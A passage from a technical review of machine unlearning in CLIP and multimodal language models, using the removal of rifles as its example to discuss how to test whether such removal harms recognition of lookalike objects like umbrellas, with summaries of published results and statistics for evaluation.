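Neither part of the retain set tests umbrellas, however, because the questions concern either the harmful keywords or the harmful images. Chen and colleagues also collected 600 harmless images to study refusals, but they found these through safe counterparts of the harmful keywords rather than through visual resemblance.

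The scoring is also too coarse for lookalikes. One of Chen and colleagues' measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order. "The image shows a black umbrella leaning against a wall" shares nine of its ten words with the same sentence about a black tripod. They also had GPT-4o rate each answer for correctness, helpfulness and relevance, but a lookalike test should check the object's name directly.

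Engineers need to define the target as a concept rather than as a set of photos. *ICED* (2026) points out that a single image often contains both the target and harmless things. A hunting photo may show a rifle, a dog and a forest, and an update that treats the whole photo as something to forget may weaken recognition of all three.

The definition also needs a boundary between the target and its lookalikes. When Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" from image generators in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, they counted "kitten" and "tabby" as part of the target and "tiger" and "cheetah" as lookalikes. For rifles, "carbine" clearly belongs inside the boundary and "umbrella" outside it. Toy rifles and museum muskets could be counted as either, and unless the engineers decide in advance, nobody can tell whether a model that stops naming them has failed.

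No known developer document from 2025 or 2026 reports removing a visual category, such as weapons, from a deployed model. Developers describe other safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) refers to a "core safety stack" for its image generator. The model card for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano VL, in a copy hosted by DeepInfra, reports a scan of all image datasets for known child sexual abuse material, but this is training data filtering, not unlearning. Some developers may use unlearning without reporting it, but engineers who plan to remove weapons from a model have no published industrial test to follow.

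### Four ways to find lookalikes

One source of lookalikes is a hierarchy such as WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, used several measures of closeness in WordNet. The simplest is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two categories. Two categories with the same parent are two steps apart, so their similarity is 1/3. Amara and colleagues combined a hierarchy with suggestions from language models. After erasing "goldfish", for example, they tested "guppy" and "koi".

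This works less well for weapons, because a rifle's nearest siblings in the category hierarchy are other firearms. A tester has to go up several levels to find anything harmless, and by then the hierarchy may place an umbrella no closer to a rifle than a mug.

The original model's errors are a more direct guide. Cai and colleagues selected the labels that CLIP ranked among the five most likely for photos of the class they wanted to remove. For rifles, this finds the labels CLIP might give rifle photos after unlearning. A tester can also search for harmless photos that have "rifle" among their five most likely labels. That search finds individual umbrella photos at risk, and it can turn up objects the tester would not have thought to include.

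A third approach uses the cosine similarity of image features. Dolgova and Stich took each image's feature vector $h(x)$ from the layer just before the original model's output. They compared it with the average direction of the forget set:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} \cdot \bar h_F, \qquad \bar h_F = \frac{\sum_{x_f \in D_f} h(x_f)}{\big\|\sum_{x_f \in D_f} h(x_f)\big\|}$$

The average suits a uniform forget set. If engineers want to remove rifles, grenades and knives together, the average may lie far from all three, and a photo close to the knives could get a low score. For mixed sets, Dolgova and Stich suggest finding the nearest neighbours of each forgotten image or of each cluster.

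They also describe a test that needs little compute and shows where damage is likely. They take a copy of the original model, apply a single step of gradient ascent on the forget set, and measure the drop in accuracy at each level of similarity. They used this to decide how many neighbours their own method should train on, but a tester could also use it to decide where to collect more photos.

Neighbours found this way may have different shapes. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) found that image classifiers treated toucans and green mambas as similar, and attributed this to their green markings and similar habitats. The neighbours of rifles might likewise include camouflage jackets or forest paths, which belong in the test too.

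The fourth approach is to look for objects that people hold like weapons. Surveillance researchers have already collected such images, because gun detectors make the opposite mistake of flagging harmless objects as guns. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) notes that gun-like objects in the background set off false alarms, which cause panic and make people distrust the system.

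The most useful collection is probably Sohas, which is available for download from DaSCI's *Weapon Detection* page. It covers pistols, knives, banknotes, purses, smartphones and cards, which people handle in a similar way. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, lists 9,544 images in the classification version and 5,859 images with 6,446 labelled objects in the detection version.

The classification version crops each image around the object, which removes most of the person holding it, while the detection version also shows the person and the surroundings. If a model names a smartphone correctly in the crop but not in the full image, the pose or the background probably caused the error. Captions for CLIP need care because DaSCI labels banknotes "bill", which can also mean an invoice or a beak.

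A second collection, the Hands Guns and Phones dataset in *TYolov5* (2021), has 2,199 images of people using guns or phones, with boxes around the hands, guns and phones. Both collections lean towards handguns and small objects. Neither has labels for umbrellas, tripods or power drills, so the photo company would have to collect images of those itself.

### Why shape and meaning need separate tests

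A hierarchy finds objects related to rifles in meaning, while a search for similar outlines finds umbrellas and tripods. The two lists may overlap very little. Brust and Denzler compared all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, using five measures of similarity in meaning and five of visual similarity. The rank correlation between the two averages was only 0.23, where 1 means both put the pairs in the same order. Just knowing whether two classes were the same or different gave a correlation of 0.17.

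For example, an orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look quite different. "Forest" is far from most animals in WordNet, yet photos of forests resemble photos of the animals that live there.

The correlation is low partly because visual similarity is hard to measure. Agreement among the five visual measures, several of which compare images pixel by pixel, averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.89 among the five measures of meaning. A better visual measure might correlate more strongly with meaning. Still, the classifiers' confusions had a correlation of just 0.39 with similarity in meaning, so a hierarchy alone would miss many pairs that a model mixes up.

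Asking people how similar two objects are does not separate shape from meaning either. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) uses two large collections of human similarity judgments and notes that both mix what objects look like with what people know about them. To get ratings of shape alone, a tester could show people black silhouettes instead of photos.

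Results from image generators show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Amara and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, prompted it to draw related concepts, and used CLIP to check whether the pictures showed what was requested. The table gives the percentage that did for each of three erasure methods. People often mention the paired concepts together, such as the sun and the moon.

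| Erasure method | Visually similar objects | Members of the same category | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 85.0 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 36.7 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 66.9 | 70.7 |

The three methods are within about two points of one another on visually similar objects, but Receler is 30 points behind MACE on members of the same category. Testing only visually similar objects would not have revealed this gap.

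These figures measure image generation rather than recognition, and each averages only eight to ten concepts. The groups also overlap, since a tiger looks like a cat and is related to one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) also found more damage to image generation for concepts closer to the erased one, but it counted similarity in meaning and in composition together.

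A test for rifles can separate the two better, because many harmless objects share only the shape or only the meaning:

| | Unrelated to weapons | Related to weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaped like a rifle** | folded umbrella, tripod | toy rifle, if the target excludes it |
| **Not shaped like a rifle** | mug, teapot | holster, shooting target |

If the model gets worse at recognizing umbrellas but not holsters, the damage probably spreads through visual features. The opposite result would suggest that it spreads through CLIP's text encoder or, in a multimodal language model, through the language model. But holsters often appear in photos with guns, so visual features could also explain some of the drop in holster recognition.

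### Running the test

The test compares the original and unlearned models on the same photos. Before unlearning starts, the testers finalize the photos, the captions or questions, the list of labels and the rule for accepting an answer. For a multimodal language model, that rule might accept "parasol" as well as "umbrella".

They also run the original model on every photo to see what it could recognize before the removal. Amara and colleagues similarly had people check that existing image generators could draw each concept well.

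Testers should keep photos in the test whether or not the original model named them correctly, and count newly wrong and newly right answers separately. If they keep only the photos it named correctly, accuracy can fall but never rise, so even a trivial change to the model will look like damage. Keeping only its mistakes, such as umbrellas it called rifles, biases the test the other way because accuracy can't fall.

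Some lookalikes should also stay out of the retain set. In Dolgova and Stich's logistic model, fine-tuning fixed the errors on retained images but left errors on new ones. So if the engineers train on umbrellas and tripods, they should test on new photos of both and on a lookalike left out of training, such as power drills.

Distant categories, such as mugs and bicycles, serve as controls. An update may make the model slightly worse at everything, and the controls show how much of the loss on umbrellas comes from that general decline. Before the update, the model's accuracy on the controls should be similar to its accuracy on umbrellas, and its decision margins should be similar too, if possible.

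The next step is to look for a trend across bins of the similarity score $s(x)$. For each bin $B$, Dolgova and Stich calculated how far the unlearned model's accuracy fell short of that of the retrained reference:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}}(B) = \text{Acc}_{\text{retrain}}(B) - \text{Acc}_{\text{unlearn}}(B)$$

A gap that grows steadily from the least similar bin to the most similar is better evidence of spread through shared features than one bad result on umbrellas. But named objects still need their own test, since the most similar bin may contain hardly any umbrellas.

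Dolgova and Stich took about 26 minutes to retrain their ResNet-56, compared with 1.8 seconds for gradient ascent. For a large VLM, engineers usually have to compare against the original model instead of a retrained one, so the drop they measure may include some loss from the missing data. Training a much smaller model of the same type with and without rifle data would give a rough idea of whether the missing data affects recognition of umbrellas.

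A method that removes little will usually do little harm elsewhere, so a comparison between methods also has to account for how much each one removed. In the image-generation tests, a method called UCE kept accuracy on visually similar objects at 82.7%, close to the original 85.0%. But CLIP still detected the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's pictures that should no longer have shown it, compared with 8.1% for Receler.

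Combining removal and preservation into a single score hides this trade-off. Receler has the highest combined score for visually similar objects in the results Amara and colleagues report, even though it lost nearly 20 points on the lookalikes. The photo company would do better to set a required level of removal first, then compare the damage to lookalikes among the methods that reach it.

### Recall and precision

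Recall is the share of umbrella photos that the model calls umbrellas. Precision is the share of photos called umbrellas that really show one:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{umbrellas called umbrellas}}{\text{all umbrella photos}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{umbrellas called umbrellas}}{\text{all photos called umbrellas}}$$

Unlearning can lower a model's precision or recall without changing the other. Suppose a test has 100 umbrella photos, 100 rifle photos and some photos of other objects. The original model calls 90 of the umbrellas and 5 of the other objects umbrellas, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 90/95, or 95%. After unlearning, it still calls those 95 photos umbrellas, but it also calls 40 of the rifles umbrellas. Recall is still 90%, but precision has fallen to 90/135, or 67%. People who search for umbrellas in a photo service that uses this model would now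 find rifles among the results.

Precision depends on the mix of photos in the test. With only 10 rifles and the same error rate, the model would call 4 of them umbrellas, and precision would be 90/99, or 91%. The error rate, here 40% of rifles, is therefore worth reporting alongside precision.

Some loss of precision is normal even in a model that was never trained on the unwanted category. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with the automobiles left out. The classifier tended to call automobiles trucks, because that was the most similar label it had.

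To measure this tendency, they trained a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes using only the image model's score for "truck", then applied it to automobile photos. With the retrained models, it classified 90% of the automobiles as trucks. The figure was 77% for a model fine-tuned on the retained images, 35% for one unlearned with random labels and 17% for one unlearned with gradient ascent.

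Gradient ascent thus caused less of this confusion than retraining did. Such a low figure is a fault if the goal is to match the retrained reference, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show that it can reveal that someone has unlearned the class. For a useful photo service, however, rifles in the umbrella results are a problem even if retraining would also have put them there. A report on the removal should therefore give the precision of both the reference and the unlearned model.

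Removing rifles can also raise recall. Suppose CLIP gives a photo of a folded umbrella these cosine scores:

| Caption | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| rifle | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| umbrella | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| walking stick | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Before unlearning, the model calls the umbrella a rifle. Afterwards it labels it correctly, although its score for "umbrella" has fallen. Deleting "rifle" from the list of labels would have corrected this error without unlearning.

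The test should therefore score each photo twice, once with "rifle" among the labels and once without. In the example, the shorter list gives the right answer before and after unlearning, but the lead of "umbrella" over "walking stick" shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03. The longer list shows what users would see if the service kept the "rifle" label, while the shorter one shows how unlearning affected recognition of the umbrella itself.

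### Averages and sample size

An overall average can hide losses on several lookalikes, just as it hid the loss on couches. As an illustration, take a test with 1,000 classes and the same number of photos in each. If accuracy falls by 40 points on five lookalike classes and stays the same on the other 995, the overall drop is

$$\frac{5 \times 40}{1000} = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

Cai and colleagues measured a drop of about that size on the remaining ImageNet classes after removing revolvers from CLIP. An average of this kind could not rule out that their model lost the ability to recognize some lookalikes, though the match does not show that it did.

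A separate lookalike test needs enough photos to give a clear answer. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the testers run both models on the same 400 lookalike photos. After unlearning, $b = 60$ photos are newly wrong, $c = 20$ are newly right, and the other 320 have not changed. The drop in accuracy is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{60-20}{400} = 10 \text{ points}$$

and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of photos, is

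$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{80-4}}{400} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 6 to 14 points. With 100 photos and the same proportions, it would run from about 1 to 19 points, too wide to tell whether the damage was trivial or severe.

Using the same photos for both models makes the result more precise. If the testers had used 400 photos for the original model and a different 400 for the unlearned one, and found accuracies of 80% and 70%, the interval would have been about 4 to 16 points.

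The last step is to subtract the drop on the controls. Suppose that 24 of 400 control photos are newly wrong and 16 newly right, a drop of 2 points with a standard error of 1.6. The extra loss on lookalikes is then 10 − 2 = 8 points. Its standard error combines the two uncertainties:

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

This gives an interval of about 3 to 13 points. The 8-point figure estimates the drop associated with resemblance to rifles. A customer with umbrella photos still sees the full 10-point drop, so the results should include both numbers.

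These intervals assume that the photos are independent, but frames from the same video are not, so 400 frames from ten videos may carry little more information than ten photos. Because the images in the Hands Guns and Phones dataset come from YouTube videos, a tester should treat all frames from one video as a single unit when calculating the interval.

The intervals also don't account for differences between unlearning runs, which can be large for methods that use random labels. Repeating the procedure several times would show how much the drop varies. The number of categories also matters. If all 400 photos show umbrellas, the result may be precise for umbrellas, but it won't show whether the model got worse at recognizing tripods or power drills.

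## What happened when revolvers and other objects were removed from CLIP

The most direct test of how removing a weapon affects recognition of similar objects is in an appendix by Cai and colleagues. Their method, SLUG, changes one layer of the model in a single step. They used it on ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, to remove seven ImageNet classes one at a time. ImageNet is a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. For three of the seven, they also measured zero-shot accuracy on neighbouring classes, which the table gives in per cent. Before unlearning, the average accuracy over the other ImageNet classes was 60.16%.

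| Removed class | That class, before | That class, after | Other ImageNet classes, after | Related classes, after | Likeliest confusions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 59.94 | 43.59 | 38.89 |
| Rifle | 42.86 | 0.00 | 60.08 | no test | no test |
| Basketball | 100.00 | 0.00 | 59.18 | 73.63 | 58.33 |
| School bus | 76.92 | 0.00 | 59.50 | 86.21 | 78.85 |

The related classes come from ImageNet's hierarchy, and the most likely confusions come from CLIP's top five labels. Cai and colleagues conclude that accuracy on both groups stays high and comparable to accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. The revolver row fits that conclusion poorly, because its two groups are 16 and 21 points below the ImageNet average.

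The low figures aren't evidence of damage either, because the appendix gives no accuracy for these groups before unlearning. CLIP recognised only 42.86% of rifles before unlearning, so the classes around revolvers may have been hard for it all along. Accuracy on them could equally have started at 80% and fallen by almost half. The missing baseline would have been quick to measure, since one pass over 10,000 images took Cai and colleagues about 25 seconds.

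The samples also seem to be very small. Cai and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet validation images, about ten per class, and their percentages are consistent with counts that small. The rifle figure of 42.86% matches 3 correct out of 7 (or 6 out of 14), and the 43.59% for related classes matches 17 out of 39. If these inferred counts are right, the 95% interval for the related classes is roughly 29% to 59%, and removing rifles may have changed the label of only three photos.

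The small drop in the ImageNet average doesn't rule out damage either. The drop is about 22 photos out of 10,000. If all of them came from one related group of 39 photos, that group would go from 39 correct to 17.

Even a complete table of accuracy before and after removal might show little about harmless lookalikes such as umbrellas. Cai and colleagues don't list the related classes, but revolver's closest relatives in ImageNet are rifles and assault rifles, and a company that wants to remove firearms would want accuracy on those to fall.

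### A second revolver removal

Kravets and Namboodiri (2024), in *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, also removed revolvers, and they did report accuracy before and after. Their method needs no real photos. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until CLIP assigns the image to the target class. It then adds further noise $\epsilon$ to each synthetic image $x$ and trains both encoders to reduce

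$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x+\epsilon)\| + \|g(t) - f(x+\epsilon)\|}{\|\epsilon\|}$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $t$ the caption for the class. This pulls the features of the image and the caption towards those of a noisier image, which carry less information about the class. Training changes only selected layers and stops once accuracy on the synthetic images falls below a threshold.

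The first attempt to remove revolvers failed. Training stopped because accuracy on the synthetic images had dropped to 1.6%, but the model still recognised 92% of real revolvers, down from 96%. CLIP had been less confident about the synthetic revolvers than about real ones. With more convincing synthetic images, accuracy on real revolvers fell to 16%. The table shows what else changed in that run, which used a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

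| Test photos | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revolvers | 96.0 | 16.0 |
| Other objects in Caltech101 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Car models | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| Dog breeds | 51.7 | 48.0 |
| Flower species | 66.1 | 60.4 |

Caltech101 has about 100 everyday categories, including umbrellas and wrenches, so the test must have included some plausible lookalikes. But Kravets and Namboodiri report only the average, so a 10-point loss in one category could go unnoticed.

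Flowers lost more than any other group, although they look nothing like revolvers. Kravets and Namboodiri examined a similar loss after removing three other Caltech101 categories (euphonium, minaret and platypus). The model mislabelled 106 flower photos that it had labelled correctly before the removal. In 88 of them, the correct species and the runner-up had swapped places. Flower species have close competitors among the other labels, so the correct label probably had only a narrow lead in many of these photos to begin with.

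### Faces and cars

Cai and colleagues did publish a baseline for faces. They made CLIP forget one celebrity at a time and tested it on ImageNet and on photos of 100 celebrities from CelebA. The accuracies below are again for ViT-B/32. SalUn changes only the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

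| Method | Forgotten person | ImageNet | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Gradient ascent, small steps | 0.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| Gradient ascent, steps ten times larger | 0.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| SalUn, small steps | 3.3 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0 | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| SLUG | 0.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 |

Gradient ascent with small steps lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 7.5 points on celebrities. SLUG lowered it by 0.2 and 3.1 points. If the celebrity test still included photos of the forgotten person, they would explain only about 0.7 points of each loss. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed the larger losses on celebrities. These results may not carry over to objects, though, because faces probably share more features with one another than a rifle does with an umbrella.

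Kravets and Namboodiri compared seven methods on dog breeds, car models and flower species. They removed three classes from each collection, one at a time, and averaged the results. The table below covers the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Each cell gives accuracy on the removed class, then on the other classes in the same collection.

| Method | Dog breeds | Car models | Flower species |
|---|---|---|---|
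| Original model | 59.3 / 51.6 | 39.7 / 55.8 | 84.8 / 65.9 |
| Their method, both encoders | 4.8 / 51.6 | 5.6 / 55.1 | 0.0 / 64.5 |
| Same idea, image encoder only | 42.9 / 47.0 | 12.7 / 45.7 | 69.1 / 59.0 |
| Penalty on the size of the change in features | 26.1 / 47.9 | 8.7 / 53.6 | 44.2 / 62.5 |
| Random labels, synthetic images | 32.7 / 46.5 | 35.7 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 59.2 |
| Learned noise (EMMN) | 0.0 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 12.1 |
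| Random labels, real photos and a retain set | 4.4 / 66.3 | 4.0 / 71.1 | 5.9 / 92.2 |
| SalUn, real photos and a retain set | 4.3 / 66.1 | 6.3 / 71.2 | 5.9 / 92.4 |

EMMN trains the model on noise images, some of which raise its error on the removed class while others lower its error on the rest. After this training, the model could recognise almost nothing. With Kravets and Namboodiri's own method, average accuracy on the other dog breeds was unchanged at 51.6%, so removing a class doesn't have to weaken recognition of similar ones.

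The clearest case of damage confined to similar categories comes from a larger CLIP, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Kravets and Namboodiri used the image-only version of the method to remove a pickup truck, the 2011 Ford Ranger. The model's accuracy on that truck fell from 81.0% to 4.8%, and its accuracy on all other cars fell from 65.4% to 24.7%. Its accuracy on dog breeds, flower species and the Caltech101 objects fell by one point or less in each case. When the researchers trained both encoders, accuracy on the other cars fell by only 0.1 points, but the model still recognised 16.7% of the Rangers.

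Results also varied with the class removed. On the ResNet-50 model, the two-encoder method lowered the score on the other cars by 6.3 points when it removed a Chevrolet Avalanche pickup, but did not lower it when it removed a Rolls-Royce Ghost. Kravets and Namboodiri list this as a limitation because the effect on the remaining classes is hard to predict. A good result from removing basketballs or school buses is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if rifles were removed.

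### When accuracy on retained classes goes up

In the last two rows of the table, accuracy on the other classes rose well above the original, but both methods trained on labelled photos of those classes, which would improve CLIP with or without unlearning. Accuracy fell on categories outside the retain set. One test with the ViT-B/16 encoder used random labels to remove a dog breed, with other dogs as the retain set. Accuracy on those dogs rose from 59.1% to 69.8%, but it fell from 65.5% to 47.2% on cars and from 70.8% to 49.5% on flowers.

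The same difficulty affects CLIPErase, which combines a forget term with two terms that protect retained pairs. Yang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100 by removing randomly chosen classes and comparing it with other objectives.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| KL penalty | 91.9 | 80.9 |
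| CLIPErase | 0.0 | 91.0 |

Gradient ascent alone ruined the model. With the KL version, accuracy on the forget set rose instead of falling. CLIPErase and gradient difference both removed the target completely and scored 17 to 18 points higher than the original model on everything else.

Yang and colleagues don't compare CLIPErase with a copy of CLIP trained on the same retained photos without the forget term, which would show how much forgetting reduced retained accuracy. They did test the forget term alone, and it lowered retained accuracy from 72.9% to 64.1%.

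Their experiment on BLIP, another model that matches images with text, gives a better idea of how much removal harms recognition of the retained classes. BLIP already scored 97.1% on those classes, so further training had little room to improve it. CLIPErase lowered the score by 14 points to 83.1%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 42.9%. In CLIP, a gain from training could have hidden a 14-point loss.

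Yang and colleagues give no results for individual lookalike classes. One of the classes they removed was "apple", and CIFAR-100 also contains pears, oranges and sweet peppers, so the data already included the photos needed for a lookalike test. They report that "mountain" was the hardest of five classes to forget. Accuracy on it was still 8.2% in one of the two tests, and they suggest that mountains share features with other classes.

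### Forgetting one kind of monkey

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made CLIP forget marmosets while keeping three other kinds of monkey, and box turtles while keeping three other kinds of turtle (*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*). They trained with one broad label for each family, such as "monkey", so the update had to weaken the link between that label and some photos but keep it for very similar ones. Umbrellas should be easier to protect because they have their own label.

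Their method trains selected layers to forget the marmosets, retrains the model on the other monkeys, and then blends the new weights with the original ones. The table compares it with five of the established methods they adapted to CLIP. All the results use a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Method | Marmosets | Other monkeys | All ImageNet | Box turtles | Other turtles | All ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
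| Original model | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 26.0 |
| EMMN | 0.0 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.1 |
| Added noise, image encoder | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Added noise, adapted to CLIP | 2.6 | 0.4 | 17.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| Three-stage method | 0.0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 50.6 |

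Gradient ascent removed 98% of the model's accuracy on the other monkeys and 46% of its accuracy on ImageNet. For turtles, the losses were 81% and 30%. In both cases, accuracy fell most on the closest relatives, as the theory predicts.

The absolute size of these losses is less certain, because some of the collapse in the table may come from the settings rather than the methods. Zhang and colleagues ran all the learning-based methods at one learning rate. In Cai and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent at that same rate lowered the ImageNet score by 24 points, but at a tenth of the rate it lowered the score by almost nothing. The method adapted to CLIP is a version of Kravets and Namboodiri's, which did far better in their own tests. Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not find the code or the detailed settings.

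The three-stage method kept most of the accuracy on the other monkeys and turtles, but its training had included those same subgroups. ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles, is a harder test. Accuracy on it fell from 68.9% to 45.2% after the removal of marmosets and to 43.1% after the removal of box turtles. Household objects such as umbrellas and power drills have little in common with monkeys or turtles, so losses of about 24 and 26 points are worrying.

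In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove CLIP's ability to recognise the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, whose photos are tiny and blurred, while keeping its ability to recognise the sharper ones in ImageNet. With their method, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes fell from 81.3% to 7.6%. Accuracy fell by only 3.8 points on ImageNet's aeroplanes, but by 9.7 points on ImageNet as a whole. Gradient ascent again removed almost all recognition, leaving accuracy at 0.2% on ImageNet's aeroplanes and 0.1% on ImageNet overall.

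The model's performance dropped less on photos that shared a subject with the forget set than on the average photo. This is useful for making a model forget a particular set of images, but it is a problem for someone who wants the model to stop recognising rifles, because a model that fails on the photos in the forget set may still recognise rifles in other kinds of photos.

The last stage, blending, involves a trade-off between forgetting the target class and recognising everything else. In the aeroplane experiment with a larger encoder, the chosen blend lowered accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes from 69.2% to 8.8%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 62.3% to 41.2%. Another blend kept ImageNet accuracy at 60.5%, but left aeroplane accuracy at 68.8%.

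### Results for individual classes

Nearly all of these figures are averages over groups, except in an appendix table where Zhang and colleagues give accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class after their method removed ships, aeroplanes or cats.

| Class | Original | Ships removed | Aeroplanes removed | Cats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 81.5 | 78.5 | **0.0** | 72.7 |
| Car | 97.6 | 82.2 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
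| Bird | 85.6 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| Cat | 68.6 | 59.9 | 72.3 | **0.0** |
| Deer | 59.4 | 41.3 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Dog | 67.7 | 62.9 | 51.5 | 56.6 |
| Frog | 48.4 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
| Horse | 84.3 | 73.7 | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Ship | 68.1 | **0.0** | 60.5 | 51.5 |
| Truck | 54.5 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |

Resemblance explains little of these losses. Removing cats lowered accuracy by 11 points for dogs, their obvious lookalike, but by about 17 for deer and ships. Removing aeroplanes lowered accuracy by 7 points for birds and 16 for dogs, even though birds look more like aeroplanes than dogs do. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photos per class, so sampling error alone is unlikely to produce differences this large.

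Several things could explain this. The classes closest to each other in CLIP's features may not be the ones a person would expect. The method also retrained the model on the other nine classes, which could have restored recognition of the closest neighbours and left a different pattern of errors. Deer lost between 10 and 18 points whichever class Zhang and colleagues removed, so deer seem more like a class with thin margins than a neighbour of ships.

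Some classes improved. After ships were removed, accuracy on trucks rose by 24 points, while accuracy on cars fell by 15. The model may simply have become more likely to answer "truck", including for cars, which would raise recall for trucks but lower precision. Average accuracy across the nine remaining classes fell by only 4 points.

This table gives a company removing rifles a reason to test a wide range of harmless objects as well as those that look like rifles, because the worst losses may be in objects that no one expected to be affected.

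### Removing broad categories

A company may want to remove unsafe content in general instead of one kind of object. In 2024, Poppi and colleagues published Safe-CLIP, an early attempt to do this with CLIP. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method separates safe from unsafe content and then fine-tunes CLIP to change the vectors of the unsafe part. Unsafe content has many more harmless lookalikes than rifles do, from kitchen knives to medical photographs.

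Removing more classes tends to reduce accuracy on the remaining classes more. When Kravets and Namboodiri removed three flower species separately, accuracy on the other flowers fell from 65.9% to 64.5% on average. Removing all three from one model lowered it from 66.1% to 60.9%.

In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) removed whole collections of classes to test how well CLIP learns a category it doesn't know. They found that methods without real photos, including the one that had spared the other dog breeds, made CLIP forget too much when the number of classes was very high. So they switched to selective synaptic dampening, with several real datasets as the retain set.

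Yang and colleagues also tried removing a broader category, using 120,000 image–text pairs from the web. They removed every pair that mentioned a woman, man, girl, boy or person, about a third of the total. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 5.8% on those pairs and from 94.1% to 92.7% on the rest. The retained pairs had again been used in training, and the average doesn't show how accuracy changed for pictures of statues, dolls or mannequins.

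The way Kravets and colleagues score damage is a poor guide to lookalikes, although it suits their own purpose. They expect unlearning to affect similar classes in other datasets. Removing a collection that contains "biking", for example, may harm recognition of motorbikes. They therefore give similar datasets less weight in the total:

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_i w_i \times (\text{drop in accuracy on dataset } i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

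Suppose a removal lowers the score by 10 points on a dataset that resembles the target and by 1 point on a distant one. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the average drop is 1.9 points, while equal weights would give 5.5. A team worried about umbrellas should look at the 10-point drop by itself.

The same work includes a retrained reference, which the other CLIP experiments lack. Kravets and colleagues trained one set of CLIP models from scratch on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without certain classes. They used these models to check that an unlearned CLIP learns new categories from a few examples much as a model that never saw them does. Training models the same way on ImageNet without its firearms would provide a reference for tests on umbrellas, tripods and drills.

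## How multimodal language models recognise related subjects after forgetting

CLIP picks a name from a list, whereas a multimodal language model has to produce the name itself. In *SGPVT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MMUBench++ to test whether such models can still name subjects related to one they have forgotten. They published results for six targets: three public figures, two fictional characters and one dog breed, the schnauzer. None of the targets is a weapon, and the schnauzer is the closest to an object category such as rifles.

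### How MMUBench++ chooses related subjects

The benchmark extends an earlier one by the same group. For MMUBench, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Single Image Unlearning*, sampled 300 visually distinctive concepts and collected at least 50 images of each through Google. They asked LLaVA to name the central figure in each image and dropped any concept it got wrong even once, which left 20. The task is to forget what a subject looks like while keeping facts about it. To check for damage elsewhere, they averaged the scores on eight public benchmarks, so they would not have noticed a loss confined to a few related subjects.

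For MMUBench++, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for subjects directly related to each target, such as family members or associates. They collected 100 images of each subject and kept it only if their base model could identify it in at least half. They used these images only for testing.

| Target | Related subjects |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, Mike Pence, Vladimir Putin, Ivanka Trump, Melania Trump |
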